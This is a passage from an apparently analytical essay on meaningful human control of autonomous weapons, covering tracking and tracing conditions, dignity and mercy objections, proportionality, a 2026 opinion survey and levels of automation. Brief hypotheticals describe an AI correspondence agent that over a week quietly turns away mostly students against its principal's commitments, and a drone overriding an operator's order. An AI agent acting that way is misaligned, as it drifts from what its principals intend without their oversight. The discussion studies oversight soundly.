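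In another version of the case, the drone has its cameras back and spares the convoy again. The commander accepts responsibility for the drone but, after a short course, believes that it can recognise any ambulance in any weather. The programmers know about the mud but regard the drone's use as the army's business. Tracing fails because no single person both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it. The failure is easy to miss because nobody has died yet, but nobody will think to ground the drone when it rains. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see tracing as a way to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as a way to find someone to blame.

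Training can also make tracing fail in the opposite way. A commander may know all of the system's technical limits but have learned, over years of exercises, to think of the strikes as the system's doing. Making the commander legally liable would not be enough to restore control if they still did not see the strikes as their own.

Finally, suppose the commander wants the ambulances destroyed and chooses the drone without cameras because it will not spare them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander seeking an advantage knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They conclude that both conditions hold, since the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands what it does. The attack is a crime committed under meaningful human control. Control in their sense is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

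### Control from a distance

If these conditions are right, the person closest to the trigger may have no meaningful control. An operator might have two seconds to confirm each of the drone's strikes, with only a symbol on a screen to go by. Confirming helps to cause the strike, but the symbol looks the same for a tank and an ambulance, so the operator's reasons for sparing ambulances have no effect. An official who had written the rule against firing on marked vehicles a year before, and who understood the drone and accepted responsibility for it, may have far more control over the strikes. Tracking allows this because the relevant reasons may be those of designers, lawmakers or policy-makers.

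Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a dispute over timing. Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda, writing about NATO's targeting process, replied that commanders can keep control by following the proper procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that present procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could shut it down at once. A procedure can require these assessments even if the general is not capable of making them.

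People who operate the machine still have duties. Van den Hoven argued that pilots must check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a collision that they could no longer prevent when it happened. If the pilot did check but an engineer had been careless, the engineer may be responsible instead. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

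### Near and distant reasons

A single movement can serve many reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order these reasons by how close they are to the behaviour. When a car steers right, the closest or most "proximal" reason is the driver's intention to steer right. More "distal" reasons, which are usually further away in time and more general, include the intentions to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes four levels: operational (steering), tactical (overtaking), strategic (going home) and moral (respecting regulations).

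Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also proposed a simple rule for conflicts between reasons, described in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025). A car should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal reason. If several reasons pass this test, the car should act on the most proximal. In their example, Lucy asks to drive manually and the car lets her. When the car then detects an obstruction and finds that she is not slowing down, it takes back control because her safety is the more distal reason.

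For the drone, an order to hit a particular vehicle is proximal, the plan to stop an armoured column is more distal, and the law protecting medical vehicles is more distal still. Under the rule, the drone would rightly refuse an order to strike an ambulance. But distance is a poor measure of a reason's importance. Suppose the operator notices a child beside a tank and orders the drone to wait. This order conflicts with the more distal plan to stop the column, so the drone would attack unless its designers had also included the general duty to spare civilians. The rule works for Lucy because the distal reason happens to be her safety. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

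### Four properties for designers

In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into something engineers could build. These engineers, designers and philosophers, also at Delft, proposed four properties and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. The properties apply to the drone as follows.

1. **A moral operating domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which their automation works. The group would also have designers specify where a system ought to work. The drone may be able to attack in a town but have no business doing so. Software can keep it out of an area, but many moral boundaries are blurred, and people must decide when to depart from them.
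2. **Compatible representations.** People and software need compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. An operator who assumes that "armoured vehicle" excludes ambulances is in danger if the software includes them.
3. **Ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.** People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. An operator who may cancel a strike but has two seconds to do so has more authority than ability.
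4. **Links in both directions.** Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system must be aware of their responsibility at the time. Investigators must also be able to get from any outcome back to the human decisions behind it, which requires records of decisions about design, policy and use. The group admits that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

The third and fourth properties make tracing fairly concrete. The hardest part of tracking remains in the first property, which still requires someone to write down which reasons count.

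### Whose reasons count

A lawmaker, a commander and an operator may disagree about the convoy. The lawmaker's rule protects ambulances, the commander has a report that these are carrying ammunition, and the operator can see stretchers. The drone cannot follow all three, and the tracking condition does not settle whose reasons it should follow, because it requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different norms may disagree about whether a system meets the condition. In traffic, they would have a car follow the public rules rather than an individual driver's odd interpretation of them. By analogy, the lawmaker's rule should prevail, even though the lawmaker does not know what these ambulances are carrying.

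Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but no normative one. Writers on tracking had mostly described motivating reasons, such as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that their accounts need normative reasons, because an addict also responds to motivating reasons, including an overwhelming desire for the drug. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the addict lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

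This change would reverse the verdict on the commander who wants the ambulances destroyed. The drone does what the commander wants but does not respond to the convoy's protected status, so it would fail the tracking condition. Many people would welcome that result, but it makes control harder to distinguish from acting well.

It also creates a new problem, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

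1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. So the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is agent-neutral if it does not depend on who you are. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If the suffering of people in the convoy is a reason for the operator to hold fire, it is equally a reason for the designer and the minister, so a drone that responds to it does not follow any one of them.

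Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of theories of individual responsibility. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which Veluwenkamp finds most plausible. The case of the drone without cameras supports the third response, because the commander was plainly responsible even though the drone failed to track anyone's reasons for sparing the convoy.

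*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) tries to preserve a larger role for tracking. It argues that reasons apply to people through their roles. The head of a research group must keep manuscripts confidential as a member of an institution, and must make time for students as their supervisor. Even if these duties ultimately rest on agent-neutral grounds, they belong to this person because of the role. The paper limits its answer to cases where the system tracks the reasons of someone in such a role. At least three people in the valley have such roles, which are part of why they disagree. Military rank settles some of the disagreement, and the law binds everyone but often leaves the decision to somebody's judgement.

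In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control differently, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They always ask who is in control and at what level, so they don't have to pick a single person whose reasons count. For example, a government might be in control of a war while a commander has lost control of one drone. They require four things for control: setting goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and aligned goals. Unlike tracing, their definition doesn't require people to be aware of their own responsibility.

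### Can anyone measure tracking?

A system must track human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and the obvious way to check is to change a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. *CARE-Drive* (2026) provides a framework for doing this with driving models that process images and language. These models do not expose intermediate steps that engineers could compare with human reasons, so the framework checks whether their decisions respond systematically to explicitly stated reasons. An army could similarly test the drone on thousands of simulated convoys that differ only in whether the vehicles carry red crosses.

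Unlike *CARE-Drive*, which evaluates the model, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) studies the driver. It combines drivers' own reports with behavioural measures and analyses how the two are related. Reports alone would be weak evidence of control over a weapon, because the commander who overrated the drone would also have reported feeling in control.

Even a good test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice people may have to set a threshold for reliability, and they let it vary with the purpose.

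Kozlovski raises the deeper problem that reasons often do not single out a best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. Similarly, an officer deciding whether to negotiate with or punish soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, but the precision would be invented. In such cases there is no single correct output to compare the system's with.

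The same problem affects tracing. If software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, the doctor who has to answer for the choice needs to know why the software recommended that patient. Citing the patient's age is not enough when other facts favour the second patient.

The objection applies to some targeting decisions more than others. Testers can measure how well a drone tracks whether a vehicle carries a red cross, because that question has a correct answer. There is often no correct answer to whether stopping a column justifies the likely deaths in a nearby village, since military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. Tests of tracking will therefore be more useful for assessing distinction than proportionality.

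### Control without tracking

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people control many things that do not respond to reasons. A thermostat keeps an office at the temperature its owner chose. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, the owner has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under control and the owner has simply been forgetful. Likewise, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it negligently. International law does not require weapons to respond to reasons either. An anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers may be acceptable if the people who deploy it keep it away from building sites.

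Part of this disagreement disappears if "the system" includes its users, because the weapon and the people who keep it away from building sites can together respond to the reason for sparing bulldozers. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave themselves open to the objection, because when they discuss the robots of 2018 they mostly ask what the machines themselves could recognise. The two accounts still differ over the forgetful owner, who lacks meaningful control according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but, according to Wood, has it and uses it badly. Wood's description is closer to ordinary speech and makes it harder for a careless commander to plead a lack of control. Tracking is more useful to an engineer, because it identifies which reason failed to affect the outcome.

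Other critics find the whole concept too vague. Kozlovski calls it relatively vague and contested in law, citing Robbins and Davidovic among others. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), Robbins examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately, and takes "meaningful" to refer to the conditions that let people regulate a machine and accept moral accountability for it. Tracking and tracing are a proposal for those conditions, so they partly answer the complaint. But they leave much open. Kozlovski notes that the framework deliberately does not settle whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner logic.

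### Harm that no single decision reveals

Recent work applies the account to AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting has a good local explanation, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent therefore fails to track a distal reason, the professor's commitment to mentoring.

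Having the professor approve every message would defeat the purpose of the agent. The paper proposes that the professor instead write a "normative agenda" in advance, stating the agent's purposes, what it may do, which values matter and when it must consult a person. The professor would then inspect the results and revise the agenda. The paper stresses that the agenda achieves nothing unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it.

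A drone could fail in the same way if a series of individually defensible strikes left a town with no usable road to its hospital. The proposal would at least require somebody to look for such patterns. But revising the agenda after people have died is a much weaker remedy than revising it after missed meetings.

### If a machine tracked reasons perfectly

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a drone that responded correctly to every relevant reason would still not be under meaningful human control unless its behaviour could be traced to a person who understood it and accepted responsibility. That person would not have to take part in the strike or monitor it.

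Even if the drone were perfect and made no mistakes to prevent, this person might still be useful for three reasons. First, nobody could arguably justify trusting the drone unless somebody understood how it worked. Second, people's goals change, and Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control. Third, the person could answer to the families of the dead, who may want an explanation even for a lawful strike.

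None of these answers shows that a person must make the decision to kill. The philosopher Battaglia distinguishes the autonomy of a moral agent from the merely operational autonomy of a machine, and argues that this distinction supports a moral objection to giving machines authority over life and death, however advanced they become. The tracking and tracing conditions do not imply that objection, and a perfect drone could satisfy both and still be open to it.

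## Whether a decision to kill must be made by a human

Some people object to autonomous weapons because they think no machine should decide who dies. Even a drone that responded to every relevant reason and had an informed commander behind it would trouble them. Other critics object only because they expect machines to make more mistakes than soldiers. Many people hold both views, which makes the two easy to confuse. The claim that people should decide because they decide better is about performance, so engineers might one day prove it wrong. No test result could refute the moral claim that people should decide even if machines are more accurate.

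According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), opponents have come to rely more on the moral claim, partly because it is fairly easy to imagine a machine that lawfully defends a ship against incoming aircraft. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins set a strict test for such a claim in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. It must count against autonomous weapons even if they would achieve a just aim with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and an army's own troops.

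One can apply this test to a hypothetical case in which an army's best infantry unit would kill 20 civilians while driving enemy fighters out of a town, and a machine would kill 10 while achieving the same result. Both would kill the same number of fighters, all of them lawful targets. Anyone who still wants to send the infantry has to accept 10 more civilian deaths.

### Arkin's case for the machine

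The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey the law of war better than people do. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, summarises Arkin's reasons before criticising them. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its life, so designers can make it take more risks to be surer of its target. It may have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear or anger, and need not share the biases that distort human decisions. Arkin claims only that robots could do better than real soldiers, not that they would be perfect, and Sparrow finds him persuasive that American soldiers in Iraq often fell short of the law's standards.

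*Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) recounts an incident of the kind Arkin has in mind. In July 2007 the gunner of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq killed eleven unarmed people, including Reuters photojournalists, after mistaking a camera for a gun. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that the gunner's feelings at the time made a harmless object look threatening. A machine would not make the mistake for that reason, though its software might misidentify the camera for another reason.

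Sparrow doubted in 2016 that software could reliably tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, so this part of the criticism is weaker now. Sparrow's examples that depend on context are harder for software to handle. In some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. An unconscious soldier, whom the law protects, may look just like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought a computer would need human-level general intelligence to judge such cases, but that is a prediction about technology, and Lim warns that predictions about what technology can't do are usually wrong. Sparrow also accepts that machines can reliably identify military objects in narrower settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare.

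Sparrow also disputes the standard itself, suggesting that when innocent lives are at stake, the right standard may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. That is true of the soldier, but the commander in the invented case must choose between two forces that will both make mistakes, and sending the infantry would come no closer to perfection.

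*No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) raises a better worry about comparing totals. A machine might break the law less often than soldiers but occasionally do something no decent soldier would do, such as deliberately shooting a toddler. Zając argues that the law should not allow a weapon capable of such acts. If so, an army would have to check what kinds of mistakes caused the ten deaths before it could call the machine better.

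### What evidence would bear Arkin out

A fair comparison would require machines and soldiers to carry out the same missions, in places where civilians live and against an enemy who tries to deceive them. Investigators would have to count wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians, and do it on the ground, not only from the air.

A comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons should also give the soldiers the machine's sensors and software. Much of what Arkin lists as advantages of machines, including better sensors and faster use of information, would equally help a person who makes the final decision. Someone who flies a drone from another continent is in no physical danger either, so even the willingness to take risks does not require autonomy. The remaining advantages are speed and freedom from anger, bias and fatigue. Evidence that machines outperform a frightened patrol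 with rifles would therefore be weak evidence for removing the person from the decision.

The United States funds a programme called ASIMOV to develop some of the measurements. According to *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the programme's benchmarks should show how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Such scores would be relevant to Arkin's claim only if experienced soldiers took the same tests.

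### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force against a person, however well machines perform. In a passage that Lim quotes, he calls a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and argues that it cannot understand what it means to use force against a person. Peter Asaro also wants a human to review every use of lethal force, even if the automated process is measurably better. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, sees the problem as violence by a non-conscious machine against a conscious being.

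"Dignity" in this debate usually means the worth that people have simply because they are human. Lim turns the argument into premises, using emotion to explain what the machine lacks:

1. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, the killer has no emotions.
2. A killer without emotions kills disrespectfully.
3. It is wrong to kill someone disrespectfully.
4. So it is wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill anyone.

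Emotion matters here because only someone who can feel loss, supposedly, can understand how serious it is to take a life.

Lim mainly attacks the second premise. Soldiers vary in what they can feel, and in battle they rarely have time to feel the gravity of each shot. If respect required this, much ordinary killing in war would also be wrong. A defender could reply that soldiers who kill without thinking do fail in a duty to the enemy. But then soldiers and machines often fail in the same way, so the argument applies to both. Lim also argues that machines might one day have emotions, but this is irrelevant to weapons that have none.

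In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) rejects the dignity argument from the victims' point of view. Birnbacher argues that someone under attack has no reason to care whether the attacker understands the value of life, because a crewed bomber would threaten them just as much. Nor are people killed by a machine worse off than people killed by a human. Lim also rejects the dignity argument but doubts this reply, because people can suffer an indignity without knowing it. In the film *The Truman Show*, for example, others are using Truman even though he does not realise that his whole life is a television programme.

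Birnbacher considers only civilians because, he says, soldiers are "part of the game". Zając points out that even lawful targets have some protection, since the law forbids killing them by treachery or in ways that cause needless suffering. It therefore makes sense to ask whether killing them by machine wrongs them too.

The hardest objection to answer is that other weapons, such as shells, also kill without respect for the victim. Michael Horowitz, whom Lim quotes, asks why death by robot should be worse than being bludgeoned, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, notes that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons and no others have, and that always violates dignity. Landmines also kill victims whom no human chose, and no weapon understands death. Koch, in *Human dignity and autonomous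 robotics*, adds that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and in misery, so a machine that killed at once might be better for dignity.

In the invented case, Asaro's rule would require the army to send the infantry. According to Zając, Heyns held that dignity mainly protects the people an attack targets. The ten extra civilians would then die to spare enemy fighters an indignity. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, correctly reply that protecting civilians does not make it acceptable to kill combatants by machine. But this shows at most that killing by machine involves some wrong. Showing that the wrong outweighs ten lives would take a further argument. Zając reports that Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but does not consider dignity the most compelling reason for one.

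The dignity argument is more convincing for policing than for war. The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) shows that Heyns used the phrase "affront to human dignity" about unmanned systems in law enforcement. A suspect keeps the full right to life and can expect an officer to look for an alternative to shooting, while an enemy fighter may be killed without warning. In war, the concern is a better fit for the Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban that also covers weapons aimed at missiles.

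### Respect between persons

Sparrow's own argument does not depend on emotion. It starts from *War and Massacre*, a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". Soldiers do this when they recognise what makes someone a lawful target and take seriously the possibility that the person is not one. Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

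1. Killing in war is permissible only if the killer has this relationship of respect with the person killed.
2. A machine cannot have such a relationship with anyone.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a target, no person decides whether the target lives or dies.
4. So killing with an autonomous weapon is disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow himself identifies the third premise, which treats the robot as the killer, as the weak point. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launches it, and that officer may respect the enemy as much as someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. The missile officer probably does not know who is there, and someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill. If respect is possible with these weapons, it is possible with autonomous ones. Sparrow notes that the comparison could instead make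 people more uneasy about mines.

Sparrow then bases the case against autonomous weapons on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Which acts express contempt is partly up to each society. Sparrow believes that most people would see sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person like vermin, and cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea. On this view, autonomous weapons would be evil in themselves even if the officer is the real killer. Sparrow admits that convention is a weaker basis than opponents of these weapons might like.

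Jenkins and Purves reply in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They argue that if an army may send soldiers, sending a machine that would kill fewer civilians can be consistent with respect. Writing with Skerker, they add that poison gas and napalm seem evil because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do. Convention can explain why an army should not insult the enemy dead, since the army loses little by refraining. In the invented case, ten people die because the army respects the convention, and it is hard to see how a shared understanding about what counts as contempt could justify that.

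Skerker and colleagues nevertheless try to save part of Sparrow's argument. They treat soldiers as parties to a contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by people who can understand the value of a human life. A robot has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so it cannot hold the permission to kill, and a soldier cannot transfer that permission to it. This would explain how a machine could wrong a fighter whom any enemy soldier was free to shoot. But the argument depends on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, which Skerker and colleagues adopt without fully defending. It also shares a problem with Sparrow's argument, because if the robot is a tool, the officer is using the permission rather than transferring it.

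### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot kill from the right motives. Skerker and colleagues trace the concern to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's inner disposition as well as the act. In premises, the argument is:

1. Soldiers who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
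3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. So they cannot meet a requirement that soldiers must meet.

Skerker and colleagues point out that the objection can also count in favour of machines, because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Suppose a soldier joins up out of hatred for the enemy's people and enjoys killing them, but shoots only lawful targets. Many would still find this soldier disturbing, so motives do seem to matter. But they would be disturbed by the soldier's hatred, which a machine does not have. If many soldiers kill from hatred or revenge, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

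The first premise could mean that a good motive must be present or that a bad one must be absent. Only the first reading counts against machines, and it would require the army in the invented case to let ten more civilians die so that somebody with good intentions fires each shot. The officer who chooses the machine because it spares civilians also has a good motive, and that may be all we can reasonably require.

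### Mercy

A sniper sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream. The soldier is a lawful target, but the sniper may decide not to shoot, and no law requires the sniper to explain why.

Autonomous weapons would remove this possibility. *No Right To Mercy* discusses a related concern of the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, that a machine always attacks once it has identified a legitimate target. Leveringhaus (2022) examines the broader argument that such weapons replace human agency with an artificial kind. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes empathy as a check on killing that works only if people control whom to target and when to fire. The argument has three steps:

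1. It is valuable that the person who could lawfully kill someone is free to spare them.
2. A machine has no such freedom.
3. So something valuable is lost when machines replace soldiers, even if they never break the law.

Zając thinks the argument from mercy is the only argument from dignity that is both valid and distinct from other objections, but finds it too weak to justify a global ban. Zając argues that nobody has a right to mercy. If a sniper owed it to a soldier to spare him, doing so would be justice rather than mercy. A lost chance of mercy therefore wrongs no one in particular and is one loss to weigh against others.

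A sniper who can depart from the rules to spare a lawful target can also depart from them to shoot a prisoner, and a machine that could do neither might save more lives. Programmers could also make the machine hold fire on soldiers who are washing or asleep, though these soldiers would be spared by a policy and not by somebody who saw a fellow human being and showed mercy. Artillery crews and bomber pilots never see the people they kill, so giving their decisions to a machine would remove little opportunity for mercy.

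The argument applies most strongly to infantry at close range, as in the invented case. If the soldiers spared thirty fighters who could safely be left alive, the infantry might be the better choice despite the ten civilians. The case rules this out because both forces kill the same number of fighters.

Soldiers can also refuse orders that are legal but immoral, or refuse to fight in a war they think unjust, and an army of machines would not. Zając accepts this as a real worry about consequences. It is a reason to fear governments with such armies, even if using machines would save ten civilians in one town.

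### Proportionality as a value judgement

Dignity, respect, motives and mercy mostly concern the people an army is trying to kill. The argument from proportionality concerns bystanders. It starts from the lack of a common unit for civilian harm and military advantage:

1. Somebody must decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage is worth.
2. This is a judgement about values, and no amount of data settles it.
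3. Only people have the standing to make such judgements about human lives.
4. So a person must judge whether each attack is proportionate.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC cite Heyns for the view that proportionality needs "distinctively human judgement", and the Holy See for the view that nobody can put prudential judgement into algorithms. Both views are risky as predictions about what computers can do. The third premise is safer because it concerns who is entitled to decide. Even if a machine gave the same answers as an experienced commander, people could still object that nobody had given it the authority to decide.

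Zając would reply that a process that consistently matches the recommendations of human experts responds to the law's concerns and cannot be arbitrary. That is fair, but questions of proportionality often have no correct answer, so a test could show at most that the process agrees with commanders.

A stronger objection is that people could make the value judgement beforehand. A commander might tell the machine to attack a particular type of target only if it expects no more than two civilian deaths. The machine would then estimate the harm and apply the commander's limit. But the military advantage of attacking a target can change after the limit is set. A bridge, for example, matters much less once an enemy column has crossed it. Sparrow lists other things that affect the judgement, including whether the army could achieve its aim by other means, what would happen if it held its fire, and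 whether it would get another chance to attack.

The argument therefore shows that a person has to set the value of the target, and set it again when circumstances change, but not that a person must approve every shot. In a clash between submarines far from any civilian, there may be no civilian harm to weigh against that value.

The totals in the invented case also don't show whether each attack was proportionate. Eight of the ten civilians the machine killed might have died in one attack on an unimportant lookout post. That attack could be unlawful even though the machine killed half as many civilians as the infantry. An army that wanted the lower total would still need someone to decide that the lookout post was not worth eight lives.

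### Public conscience and public opinion

Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899 and is now part of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects civilians and combatants under principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch and IHRC consider the clause relevant because existing law does not specifically address weapons without meaningful human control. They also argue that machines cannot feel the compassion that the principles of humanity require. The clause does not specify how to determine what public conscience dictates. Opinion polls are one possible source of evidence, and Sparrow's argument from convention needs the same kind of evidence.

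For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 adult internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. A separate question asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

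| Average answer, 1 to 7 | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
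| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Respondents also agreed, strongly in most countries, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. Many evidently endorse this principle and still consider it fairly appropriate to use a weapon that seems to break it. They may have been thinking of enemy tanks or missiles, since the question described a defensive system and mentioned "units", not people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have shown a closer link between agreeing with the principle and opposing the weapon.

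They also examined what predicted people's answers. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. In a follow-up analysis that they had not preregistered, they looked at the autonomous system alone. A one-standard-deviation rise in principled opposition was associated with a 0.17-point drop in support, while the same rise in belief that AI benefits society was associated with a 0.74-point increase. The survey took place at one time, so it cannot show what caused these attitudes.

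The averages probably overstate acceptance slightly, because they exclude people who answered none of the six questions, and these people tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle. The share of people who chose "cannot assess" ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. Respondents also disagreed a good deal, even where the average was near the middle of the 7-point scale. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the standard deviation for the autonomous system was almost 2 points.

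These results are a problem for Sparrow's argument from convention, which needs a widely shared feeling that killing by robot shows contempt. The survey found wide agreement on the principle but far from general revulsion at the weapon. Governments can learn from the survey that fully autonomous weapons would meet more public resistance than software that recommends targets.

The survey cannot show whether killing by machine is wrong. Most moral arguments do not depend on public opinion, and Sparrow's does only because it makes the wrong depend partly on what people think. The respondents were also not told about accuracy or civilian deaths, so nobody knows how they would have judged a machine that kills ten civilians instead of twenty. Jungherr and colleagues cite earlier work by Horowitz and Maxey, which found that some people's opposition depends on results, and those people might change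 their minds.

The survey left out Ukraine and other places at war, where people have more at stake. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did more damage. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats is coerced and cannot count as consent. He is right, so an army could not use the residents' preference for the machine to justify attacking the town. But if the army is going to attack anyway, that preference is still a strong reason to send the machine.

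## How people and machines decide together, and what experiments show

Comparing an infantry unit with a machine leaves out the most common arrangement, in which a person and a machine work on the same decision. Hundreds of experiments have tested the common assumption that such a pair will combine the strengths of both, but few concerned the use of force and even fewer involved soldiers.

### Ways to divide one decision

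The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale for dividing a decision in 1978, in a study of undersea vehicles that people operate from a distance. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
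4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, whatever the person wants.

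Software that recommends targets usually works at levels 2 to 4, or at level 5 if approval also launches the strike. Aegis in automatic mode works at about level 6. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operator is in effect at level 10.

The scale does not suit software that only informs, for example by labelling the vehicles in a video. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An air force might automate the search for vehicles almost completely, while an officer still chooses which ones to attack and a pilot releases the bomb. The researchers thought that designers should automate the choice of action less when mistakes would have serious consequences.

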